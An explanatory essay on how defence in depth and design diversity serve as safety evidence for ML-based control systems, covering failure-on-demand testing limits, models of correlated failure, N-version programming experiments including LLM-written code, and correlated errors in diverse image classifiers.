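# Defence in depth and diversity as independent evidence for the safety of AI-based control systems

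## What are defence in depth and diversity, and why would they count as evidence?

In safety engineering, defence in depth means putting several layers of protection between a hazard and the people it could hurt, so that each layer can stop what the earlier ones let through. Diversity means performing or protecting the same function by different means, so that one cause is less likely to defeat all of them. Nuclear engineers used both ideas long before controllers included machine learning (ML). Engineers usually show that software is safe by testing it and analysing its design, but both methods fall short for software that learns its behaviour from examples. Designers therefore surround the learned part with other layers and use this arrangement as part of their evidence for safety, arguing that the layers will not all fail at once.

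### The parts of an AI-based control system

An AI-based control system controls something physical, such as a car, a drone or a power plant, and uses machine learning (ML) for some of the work. Developers train the ML part rather than write it rule by rule. Training adjusts millions or even billions of numerical weights until the software does well on example data. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide such a system into perception and action. Perception turns sensor readings into a local model, which is the system's current picture of its surroundings. For a car, the model covers the road layout, the signals, the other vehicles, and the pedestrians and what they seem about to do. Action combines the model with knowledge of how things move, such as braking, tyre friction and human reaction times, to decide what to do. Perception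 commonly uses ML, and action can use it too.

The division matters because a proposed manoeuvre is easier to check than perception. Conventional software can test the manoeuvre against the local model, since people know the physics and can write it down. But if perception has overlooked a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the model too, so the test cannot detect that the manoeuvre would hit them.

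A guard, or monitor, is a component that does this sort of checking during operation and overrides the main controller, called the primary system, when a safety limit is near. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, calls this pattern the Simplex architecture: a decision module hands control to a simple, verified fallback whenever the system approaches the edge of its safe envelope. When either of two components could keep the system safe on its own, engineers call them channels and the pair a 1-out-of-2 system. The pair fails only if both channels fail on the same occasion, so the main worry is common-cause failure, in which one shared cause, such as a blinded sensor or a wrong requirement, makes both fail.

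Many safety functions act only occasionally, and each occasion on which one is needed is called a demand. For a reactor protection system, Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, define a demand as a set of circumstances, represented by sensor readings, that requires the reactor to shut down and stay safe. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that a channel or system fails on a demand drawn at random from operation. Functions that run all the time, such as flight control, need a different measure, usually failures per hour.

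Before a critical system enters service, somebody has to show that it is safe enough. Validation checks that the requirements would deal with the hazards, and verification checks that the finished system meets its specification. An assurance case sets out the full argument, in which evidence supports smaller claims and those support a top claim about safety. Diversity enters as the smaller claim that the layers of defence are unlikely to fail together.

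### How far testing can go

Suppose a channel's true pfd is exactly 1 in 1,000. It gets through *n* unrelated demands without a failure with probability 0.999 to the power *n*, and at *n* = 4,603 that probability drops just below 1%. So an assessor who has watched 4,603 representative demands pass without a failure can claim, with 99% confidence, that the pfd is no worse than 1 in 1,000. This is the figure that Littlewood and Wright give. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, state the general rule: after *N* failure-free tests the upper bound on the pfd is approximately

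ln(1/α) / *N*,

where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. At 99% confidence ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so the number of tests is 4.6 divided by the target. Each factor of ten in the target costs a factor of ten in tests. A table from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reproduces, shows the same progression: 46 demands for a pfd of 1 in 10, then 460, 4,600 and 46,000.

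A single failure raises the number of test demands needed for 99% confidence in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000 from 4,603 to 6,636, and a regulator will normally insist on a repair before testing continues. Under the rule that Littlewood and Wright propose, a system that fails on its 1,000th demand must, once repaired, pass another 5,635 without failing. They also warn against reading too much into a pass. The assessor cannot simply treat the pfd as 1 in 1,000 and predict years of safe operation from it, because the remaining 1% of doubt covers every pfd from 1 in 1,000 up to certain failure.

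These numbers are manageable for a protection system with a modest target. For example, the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, went through 5,000 simulated demands. The numbers become unachievable in aviation, where a catastrophic failure is allowed only about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing to that level would take roughly 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running in parallel.

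The tests must also meet certain conditions. Bishop and Povyakalo list those in IEC 61508, including that test demands follow the same distribution as real ones and that some mechanism reliably detects each failure. The second condition is easy to meet for a reactor, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. Perception has no such simple answer to check against. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes an autonomous golf cart that was meant to react to a picture of a car printed on a panel. In the laboratory, its object detector often labelled the whole panel a bed, most likely because of the white space around the picture. The fully virtual simulator had shown no problem of this kind, and no number of successful runs in it would have revealed the fault.

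### Why ML resists analysis

Aircraft software does reach its targets, so something other than testing must account for this. Engineers examine the design and the code until they have good grounds to believe that few or no faults remain. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) expresses the probability of failure on demand (pfd) as the chance that the software is faulty multiplied by the chance that it fails on a demand if it is faulty. Confidence from analysis lowers the first factor, and a feasible amount of testing then limits the second.

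If an assessor knows nothing beyond the test results, *n* hours without failure give only about even odds of another *n* hours without failure. Bloomfield and Rushby report that if the assessor is already 95% confident that the software is free of faults, the same *n* hours support a prediction of about 10*n* more. That figure comes from conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which starts from the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with the assessor's beliefs and updates them using the test results.

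ML breaks the chain at the analysis step. An engineer can read a braking routine and explain why it works in every case, but can't do the same from a neural network's weights. Researchers have begun to link learned concepts to particular groups of artificial neurons, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge that this is still some way short of the understanding assurance needs.

"Detect every pedestrian" also has no mathematical definition that a proof could use, so researchers prove other properties, such as robustness, which means that a small change to an image will not change the network's answer. These proofs have so far scaled only to relatively simple systems, and a perfectly robust network can still be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that some ML, vision in particular, may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, though they are more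 hopeful about ML used for planning. An assessor of ML perception must therefore rely on testing, without the prior confidence that would keep the amount of testing practical.

### The nuclear ladder

In nuclear plants, layers of defence can compensate for a component that nobody can fully trust. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three systems, each with a different job and trusted to a different degree, and propose a similar arrangement for a self-driving car.

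| Layer in a nuclear plant | Counterpart in a car | What the safety argument trusts it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Control system: runs the plant efficiently and safely | Primary system, with ML | Operate well; no guarantee of the safety target |
| Limitation system: steps in to keep the plant inside a safe envelope while it goes on operating | Separate safety-focused system, also with ML | Make emergencies rarer; no guarantee either |
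| Shutdown system: stops the plant when safety limits are violated | Conventional emergency backup, such as automatic braking | Meet the safety target |

The upper two layers are carefully engineered, but the bottom layer provides the guarantee. Shutdown settings also leave a margin. Under the US nuclear regulator's definition in NRC's *Limiting safety system settings*, automatic protection must correct the situation before the plant exceeds the safety limit.

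Even if the last layer provides the safety guarantee, a middle layer is useful because it reduces how often the last one has to act. Emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and so is a car that brakes hard for no good reason. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a primary system that classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup would detect an unknown obstruction and brake hard at the last moment, whereas a safety system that detected it earlier could already have changed lanes. Fewer demands also give the last layer fewer chances to fail. With a pfd of 1 in 1,000, it fails about once a century if it faces ten demands a year, and about once in a thousand years if it faces one. These figures are illustrative, and they hold only if the demands that still reach the last layer are no harder than the ones the middle layer removed.

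Having several layers can also reduce how reliable each one needs to be. Littlewood and Wright explain that the reactor protection software they discuss could have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) as high as 1 in 1,000 because other systems backed it up, most notably a simple secondary system with no software.

### Three meanings of "independent"

The test arithmetic shows why this appeals to an assessor. Directly testing for a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in a million takes about 4.6 million failure-free demands. Two channels that each need to reach only 1 in 1,000 take about 4,600 apiece, and if they fail independently, their joint pfd is the product, one in a million. The whole saving depends on that independence. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a related phrase. Slides from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, quote the agency's principle that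 defence in depth needs the "independent effectiveness" of its levels. In safety arguments, "independent" can mean three different things.

Channels are *developed separately* if different teams built them without copying from each other, perhaps using different tools, sensors or training data. A manager can arrange this, and an auditor can confirm it from the records.

Two channels *fail independently* if, when one fails on a demand, the other is no more likely than usual to fail on it too. Only this kind of independence justifies multiplying their probabilities of failure to get the probability that both fail.

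*Supported by separate evidence* describes the safety argument. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for "production excellence", which covers how the supplier built the system, and for "independent confidence building measures", such as statistical tests on the delivered version. Bishop and Povyakalo place the Sizewell B tests in the second group. (Littlewood and Wright, in what appears to be the same case, say that the utility volunteered its statistical test outside the licensing process.) Both kinds of evidence concern the same software, so an assessor can have separate evidence without any diversity.

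Developing systems separately does not make their failures independent, because the developers still face the same problem and some demands are hard for everyone. In experiments with conventional software, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby point to a 2023 accident in San Francisco, in which another car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a driverless taxi, and ask whether any test set would have included such an event. A second perception system from another company might well have been just as unprepared for it.

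Separate teams can also make the same mistake because they work from the same requirements. In a companion paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification. They trace all of the software-related failures to requirements that did not deal with the hazards, as in the two 737 MAX crashes, where the design did not allow for a fault in a single sensor. If that record is any guide, the most dangerous errors are in the requirements that every team receives before it starts work. If two teams implement the same wrong requirement flawlessly, their systems will fail on exactly the same demands.

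Tests of two detectors can share the same flaws even if separate teams developed the detectors. An assessor may test both in the same simulator and against the same labels. An unrealistic simulator or a batch of wrong labels would then make both results unreliable, so the two test reports would not count as independent evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diversity makes systems more reliable, but they question whether anyone can say by how much in a particular case. Showing directly that joint failures are very rare would require the impossible amount of testing that diversity was supposed to avoid. They conclude that diversity probably raises safety significantly but raises confidence in safety much less. They accept that modest confidence in independence is achievable, which may be enough for a middle layer.

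### Guarding the ML or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways a designer can respond to unverifiable ML, which they call the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives. Under the dependability perspective, the designer trusts the ML as little as possible, expects it to fail, and surrounds it with guards and backups, ideally ending in a conventionally verified one that uses no ML. A designer who takes the trustworthiness perspective tries to earn trust in the ML itself through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and automated examination. The assurance case takes no credit for the quality of the ML under a pure dependability perspective, but full credit under a pure trustworthiness perspective.

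Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end, and their reasoning is strong for guaranteed safety targets. Better training may make failures rarer, but an assurance case needs a justified bound on how often they happen, and nobody can yet supply one for complex ML. Engineers have long used off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin in critical systems by containing it in much the same way. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reaches a similar position about AI safety techniques in general, on the ground that no single technique is reliable enough to rely on alone.

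A guard is limited by what it can detect. A conventional navigation system is enough to guard a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, but a guard for a car in traffic must recognise what is around the car, and it can recognise very little without ML. Automatic emergency braking is the obvious candidate for such a guard, but in tests by the American Automobile Association it was only somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at intersections. If designers add ML to the guard so that it can detect more, they must again trust ML. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and place most real vehicles somewhere on a spectrum between the two perspectives.

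## Why can the failure rates of two diverse channels not simply be multiplied?

Multiplying the pfds of two channels assumes that they fail independently, and separately developed programs usually don't, because some demands are hard for everyone.

### Difficulty and the pair

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) formalised this observation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagined a large population of programmers, each writing a program to the same specification. On any demand *x*, some proportion θ(x) of these programs would fail. Later authors call θ(x) the difficulty of the demand. The model treats developing a new version as drawing a program at random from this population, so θ(x) is also the probability that the new version fails on *x*.

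The expected pfd of a single version is then the average difficulty, E[θ], where E stands for an average over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs. Now suppose two teams each develop a version. On one particular demand nothing connects the two programs, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging this over all demands gives the pfd of the pair:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

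E[θ]² is the product that simple multiplication gives. Var(θ), the variance of the difficulty, measures how much difficulty differs between demands. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all demands that can occur are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications, and pointed out that anyone who multiplies the pfds implicitly assumes it.

Suppose 1% of demands have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of 0. One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A pair fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, whereas multiplying the two failure rates would give 1 in 1,000,000. Multiplication gives too low a figure because the first version fails only on hard demands, and the second version fails on 1 in 10 of those, not 1 in 1,000.

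The result depends heavily on how the difficulty is spread, even if the pfd of one version stays at 1 in 1,000:

| Difficulty of the demands | pfd of a pair | Gain from the second version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 on every demand | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 on 10% of demands, 0 elsewhere | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |
| 0.1 on 1% of demands, 0 elsewhere | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times |
| 1 on 0.1% of demands, 0 elsewhere | 1 in 1,000 | None |

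An assessor who measures only the pfd of each version can't tell which of these cases applies.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example in which several versions vote and the majority wins. The average version failed on about 2 demands in 10,000, and even on the hardest demands only one version in ten failed. Five voting versions failed about a hundred times less often than one, but the improvement would have been more than 100,000 times if the versions had failed independently. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion took seventeen versions, whereas five would have been enough under independence. If more than half of programmers would get a particular demand wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that demand more likely. Adding a second channel to form a 1-out-of-2 pair can't increase the probability of failure on a demand, because the probability that both channels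 fail, θ², is never larger than the probability that one fails, θ. It can still add false alarms.

All of these results are averages over the pairs of programs that teams might have produced, so even an assessor who knew θ for every demand would not know the pfd of the two programs actually installed. Those two might fail on entirely different demands, or both might contain the same fault. For this reason, *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) considers how to predict the reliability of a specific pair.

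### Using two different methods

Separate teams that use the same methods share one difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods, each with a difficulty function of its own. If these are θ₁ and θ₂, the pfd of the pair becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁] E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

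A covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Because it can be negative, two channels can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example, suppose each method has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of demands. If the same 1% is hard for both, the pair fails on 1 demand in 10,000, as before. If their hard demands are completely different, the pair never fails. The pair's pfd equals the 1 in 1,000,000 of independent failures only if 99 out of every 100 demands that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Assuming independence here therefore means assuming that the hard demands for the two methods are very different.

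Forcing diversity means requiring the teams to use, for example, different programming languages, algorithms or data structures, in the hope that they will find different demands hard. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* (Popov, Stankovic and Strigini, 2012) calls these requirements "diversity-seeking decisions" and tests some of them, including differences in language and program structure, on a large population of programs.

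The average of (θ₁ − θ₂)² can't be negative, so E[θ₁θ₂] can't exceed the average of E[θ₁²] and E[θ₂²]. A mixed pair is therefore at least as good, on average, as two versions by a single method chosen by coin toss, but it can still be worse than two versions by the better method. A designer knows which languages the teams used but not where the hard demands lie, so only experiments can show whether a forced difference lowers the covariance.

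### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

By the mid-1980s, engineers relied on diverse software. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two for signalling around Gothenburg. The general technique is called N-version programming. It runs several separately written programs in parallel and compares or votes on their outputs. Some advocates argued that each program could then be less reliable than usual, and one suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

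Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumed in these arguments. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the same program in Pascal. It read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers had revised the specification based on an earlier experiment and told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a shared set might have removed the common faults the experiment was looking for.

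All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

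In the published counts, the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and two versions picked at random failed together on about 13. A typical pair, treated as a 1-out-of-2 system, therefore failed about 54 times less often than a single version. If failures had been independent, it would have failed about 1,900 times less often. Diversity helped a great deal, but multiplying the two versions' failure rates would have understated the pair's pfd about 35-fold.

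About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and these shared faults occurred at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. More than one programmer, when testing the angle between three points, considered only one of the two ways the points can lie on a straight line. That oversight made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Running these two versions as a pair would have given no protection on those 37 inputs. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

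Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch one-off slips more easily than shared misunderstandings, so a larger proportion of the remaining faults would be shared between versions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the resulting trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

The experiment started a bitter argument. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some proponents of N-version programming of misrepresenting what they had done. There were fair questions about the experiment's realism, since the programmers were students and their programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Knight and Leveson had answered in the original paper that the students were about to become professional programmers, that industry would probably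 duplicate only small critical functions, and that a million unusual radar events might represent twenty years of operation. They rejected independence only for this application, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's reputation suggests. They said explicitly that N-version programming might still work, but advised against using it in life-critical systems until more evidence was available.

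*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by Cai and colleagues in which better training, stable specifications and a cleaner development process greatly reduced the number of joint failures. That is a good reason not to take the 1986 numbers as typical of professional work. But even rare joint failures can be far more common than multiplication predicts. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues more generally that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that aircraft need, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

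### Thousands of contest programs

A programming-contest website later provided much larger samples. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, used the Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models to analyse 36,123 programs written to one specification. Van der Meulen's thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), drew on more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems.

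With so many programs, a researcher can discard the worst ones step by step and measure how much a second program helps as the average improves. The usual measure of this gain is the average pfd of one program divided by the average pfd of a pair. If failures were independent and the average pfd were 1 in 10,000, the gain would be 10,000. Almeida and colleagues repeated the analysis on old submissions from the same website, and for a simple number puzzle called *3n+1* they measured a gain of 168 at that average pfd. They report that this overlap between failures agrees with van der Meulen and Revilla's findings.

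Together with the factor of 54 from the 1986 counts, this makes it reasonable to expect a gain of roughly one to two orders of magnitude from a second program of moderate quality. The gain varies between tasks. At an average pfd of 1 in 100,000, it was about 2,100 for a task on factorials and only 212 for one on divisibility.

A very large measured gain from using two programs can also arise when all the faulty programs fail on the same demands. Suppose that one program in a thousand is faulty and that every faulty program contains the same fault. Two programs chosen at random are then both faulty one time in a million, so the pair fails on average one-thousandth as often as a single program, and the measured gain is 1,000. This gain comes from the large number of perfect programs in the pool. If both channels of a particular system contained the fault, the second channel would give no protection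 against it.

The contest data give some support for forcing diversity. Pairing programs in C and C++, which are closely related languages, gained little more than pairing two programs in the same language. Pairing C++ with Java or Pascal usually gained more. Contest entries are a poor substitute for safety software, however, because anyone can submit one and nobody has verified it beforehand.

### Versions written by language models

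The cost of several development teams was always a strong practical objection to diverse software. Large language models (LLMs) remove much of this cost because they can generate code. Three studies from the summer of 2026 measured whether programs written by LLMs fail together.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are LLMs with tools for running and correcting their own code. The experiment used five agent systems, three programming languages and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. In the million-test run, 27 of those 48 programs never failed, compared with six of the students' 27. (Ron and colleagues say that 24 of the students' programs failed, but the original table shows 21.) Two or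 more of the agents' programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

One mistake caused most of the shared failures. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Judging by the published counts, 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs because of this mistake. It appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal, and in programs written by agents from several vendors.

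Ron and colleagues then simulated majority voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they regard as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program mean. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting reliably suppressed the bad program's failures, but it could not help when two programs in a group shared the circle mistake and outvoted the third.

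*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tasks: 224 contest problems, with twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2, but none of the largest frontier systems. Among programs that passed basic tests, about 66% of pairs failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest inputs a problem allows, about 72% did.

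Reliability here is the proportion of cases in which a program, or a majority of several programs, passed every test for a problem. It rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Voting achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When the same model wrote all the programs, that share fell to 27% for three programs and 24% for five. The best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS, the stronger of the two, achieved alone.

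Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most used the same poor shortcut, which broke on different inputs in different programs. Failures that look different in a test report may therefore come from the same weakness, and the programs might fail together on a different set of tests.

Almeida and colleagues looked at 1-out-of-2 pairs, which are closer to a safety system than a vote is. They requested 24,800 programs for each of three contest tasks from 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini, and compared them with the old human submissions. These are the gains at matching levels of average pfd for two of the tasks:

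| Task and average pfd of one program | Gain if failures were independent | Two human programs | Two LLM programs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *3n+1*, 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 |
| *Factovisors*, 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 |

Pairing a human program with an LLM program worked best in both cases, because different inputs were hard for people and for models. On about three-quarters of the test inputs in *3n+1*, roughly 43% of the human programs failed, but only about 2.5% of those from commercial models did. The Littlewood–Miller covariance measures how far the same inputs are hard for both, and in some *3n+1* pools it was negative.

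The larger gains are less trustworthy. Pairing human programs with those of weaker, locally run models gave a gain of 2.9 million in one case, which Almeida and colleagues call deceptive because almost all of the pair's reliability came from the human program. Without the step that discards weaker programs, the human–LLM gains were only about 2, 8 and 15 on the three tasks, partly because unreliable programs leave less room for a large gain. Even so, the gains in the thousands in the table should be read alongside these lower figures.

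The studies disagree about how much it helps to combine programs written in different languages. Almeida and colleagues found large gains from combining LLM programs in C++ and Java. Nogueira and colleagues found only a modest benefit, with voting achieving 44% of the possible improvement for mixed languages and 37% for a single language. In the repeat of the 1986 experiment, both programs failed at least once in 146 cross-language pairs, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the language can expose or remove some faults, but it won't correct a mistake about geometry that the model makes in every language. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the model had a larger and more consistent effect than changing the language, while changing the prompt made almost no difference.

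### When one coding model writes both the primary system and its guard

A developer could easily use one coding model to write both the conventional code around an ML controller and the guard that is supposed to catch its errors. The assurance case should then not claim that the two pieces of code fail independently. Using separate sessions, giving different instructions or asking for an unusual solution does not change this, since Nogueira and colleagues tried three prompting styles, including one that asked for unconventional solutions, and saw almost no benefit.

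Their results on edge cases are particularly worrying for a guard, because a guard matters mainly on unusual demands that the primary system gets wrong. Programs from the same model had more similar failures than programs from different models, and that difference roughly doubled on edge cases.

This also affects how an assessor should read the guard's test results. In the example with 1% hard demands, the guard would fail on 1 in 1,000 randomly selected demands, but on 1 in 10 of those where the primary system had already failed. Testing the guard on the primary system's known failures is therefore more informative than running more random tests, though it doesn't cover failures that nobody has found yet.

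These studies may not apply to guards, because every experiment asked for the same function twice and a guard usually has a different and much simpler job. A guard that only checks whether a drone is inside its permitted airspace doesn't plan a route, so it can't make a route-planning mistake. I expect less overlap between the two programs' failures in such a case, but none of these studies measured it. The programs may still share a calculation, such as whether a position lies inside a boundary. If the model makes the same geometrical mistake in both, the primary system could steer the drone out of its airspace without the guard detecting it. Both programs could also be wrong if the model misreads a requirement before writing either one, and tests it writes from the same misreading could miss the error.

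Having a different model write the guard should help somewhat, and a human author may help more, judging by the contest tasks, but neither justifies multiplying the two channels' failure rates. For a small guard, conventional verification of the code is stronger evidence than knowing that it had a different author. Changing the author also does nothing about errors in the trained ML components, which may also be correlated. If the safety argument needs a failure rate for the pair, the assessor has to test the two channels together or use a bound that doesn't assume they fail independently.

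## Do diverse ML components fail on different inputs?

Separately trained ML components sometimes fail on different inputs, but they fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. How often they fail together depends on what the designer varied. In one set of experiments with images, a small change to the network's design had almost no effect on the correlation between failures, different training data lowered it somewhat, and different views of an object lowered it most.

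### What a designer can vary

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend several ways to make ML components diverse, including using different sensor manufacturers, training sets, development tools and architectures (the arrangement of a network's layers and connections). Designers can also vary the labels (the correct answers that people attach to training examples), the training objective (the score that training improves) and the pretrained base model (a large network already trained on general data, which a developer adapts to a particular task).

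Each change removes some shared causes of failure and leaves others:

| What differs | Shared cause it can remove | Shared causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor type | Conditions that defeat one kind of sensor, such as glare in a camera | Heavy rain or fog, hidden objects, errors in the software that combines the sensors |
| Training data | Gaps and quirks of one collection | Events so rare that no collection contains them |
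| Labels | Mistakes by one labelling team or tool | Ambiguous instructions, objects that fit none of the categories |
| Architecture | Weaknesses of one design, for example with small objects | Anything the networks learn from the same data |
| Training objective | A tendency to sacrifice the same cases for a better score | Missing data and wrong labels |
| Pretrained base model | Flaws inherited from one base model | Overlap in the public data behind most base models |
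| Toolchain | Bugs in one training framework or compiler | Errors that correct tools reproduce faithfully |

Only a different sensor changes the information that reaches the network. If glare has washed a pedestrian out of the camera image, no second network can find them in the same image. The changes can also undo each other. For example, if a team draws boxes around objects in camera images and copies them onto the lidar data, one slip of the mouse puts the same wrong label in both training sets. (Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light.)

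### Pairs of image classifiers

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured the effect of three of these choices. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset, and other pairs to classify the small colour photographs in CIFAR10. Within each pair, they used either the same or different training data, architectures and methods of setting the initial weights. They ran every combination ten times and calculated the correlation between the two networks' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same inputs.

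The table shows the two extremes. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates and correlations, assuming the two networks in each pair are equally accurate.

| Pair of networks | Average error | Correlation | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, given the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, everything the same | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| EMNIST, everything different | 10.4% | 0.58 | 1.1% | 6.5% |
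| CIFAR10, everything the same | 27.7% | 0.73 | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR10, everything different | 33.7% | 0.65 | 11.4% | 25.9% |

Different training data accounted for nearly all of the drop in correlation. However, the more diverse pairs failed together just as often on EMNIST and more often on CIFAR10, because the individual networks had become less accurate. Accuracy fell even though, according to Gottschalk and colleagues, every network trained on half of the available data. A designer who reports only a lower correlation could therefore be describing a worse system.

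Changing the architecture had almost no effect, but the two architectures differed by only one layer, so this result is weak evidence about networks with very different designs.

The researchers also sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks' outputs were. The correlation was only about 0.25 in the most uncertain group but close to 1 in the most confident groups, where if one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. Mislabelled test images could produce this pattern, and the confident groups probably contained few errors. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about using a second network only when the first is unsure.

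Training can also target the overlap directly. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty that pushed each network away from the other's wrong answers. A strong penalty lowered the correlation on EMNIST to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% by almost one percentage point.

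Five ordinary networks, each about 91% accurate, all failed together on about 4% of the EMNIST images. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about six images in a million.

Networks with different inputs had the least correlated failures. Five networks each received a flat picture of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation between their failures was about 0.24. All five failed on about 3% of the digits, some thirty times the roughly 0.09% expected if their failures were independent. Viewing a synthetic digit from five angles is also much easier to arrange than combining a camera with radar, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that the findings do not carry over directly to real sensors.

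### Object detectors in a simulated town

Fumio Machida proposed N-version machine learning in 2019, applying N-version programming to trained models. He measured a group of classifiers by its *coverage*, the proportion of inputs that at least one version gets right, and its *certainty*, the proportion that all versions get right. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, describe related measures. Xu and colleagues, also in 2019, separated errors made by only one model from errors shared by all of them, and Zoppi and colleagues later measured how often an ensemble withholds an unreliable answer.

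These measures suit a classifier that gives one answer per image. In a street scene with many objects, a single missed bicycle makes the whole image count as a failure. Nagao and Machida therefore count individual objects:

Coverage = 1 − average proportion of objects that every version gets wrong

Certainty = 1 − average proportion of objects that at least one version gets wrong

Suppose an image contains a person whom both detectors find, a bike that only one finds and a dog that neither finds. Coverage is then 2/3 and certainty is 1/3, whereas the older measures would give 0 for both.

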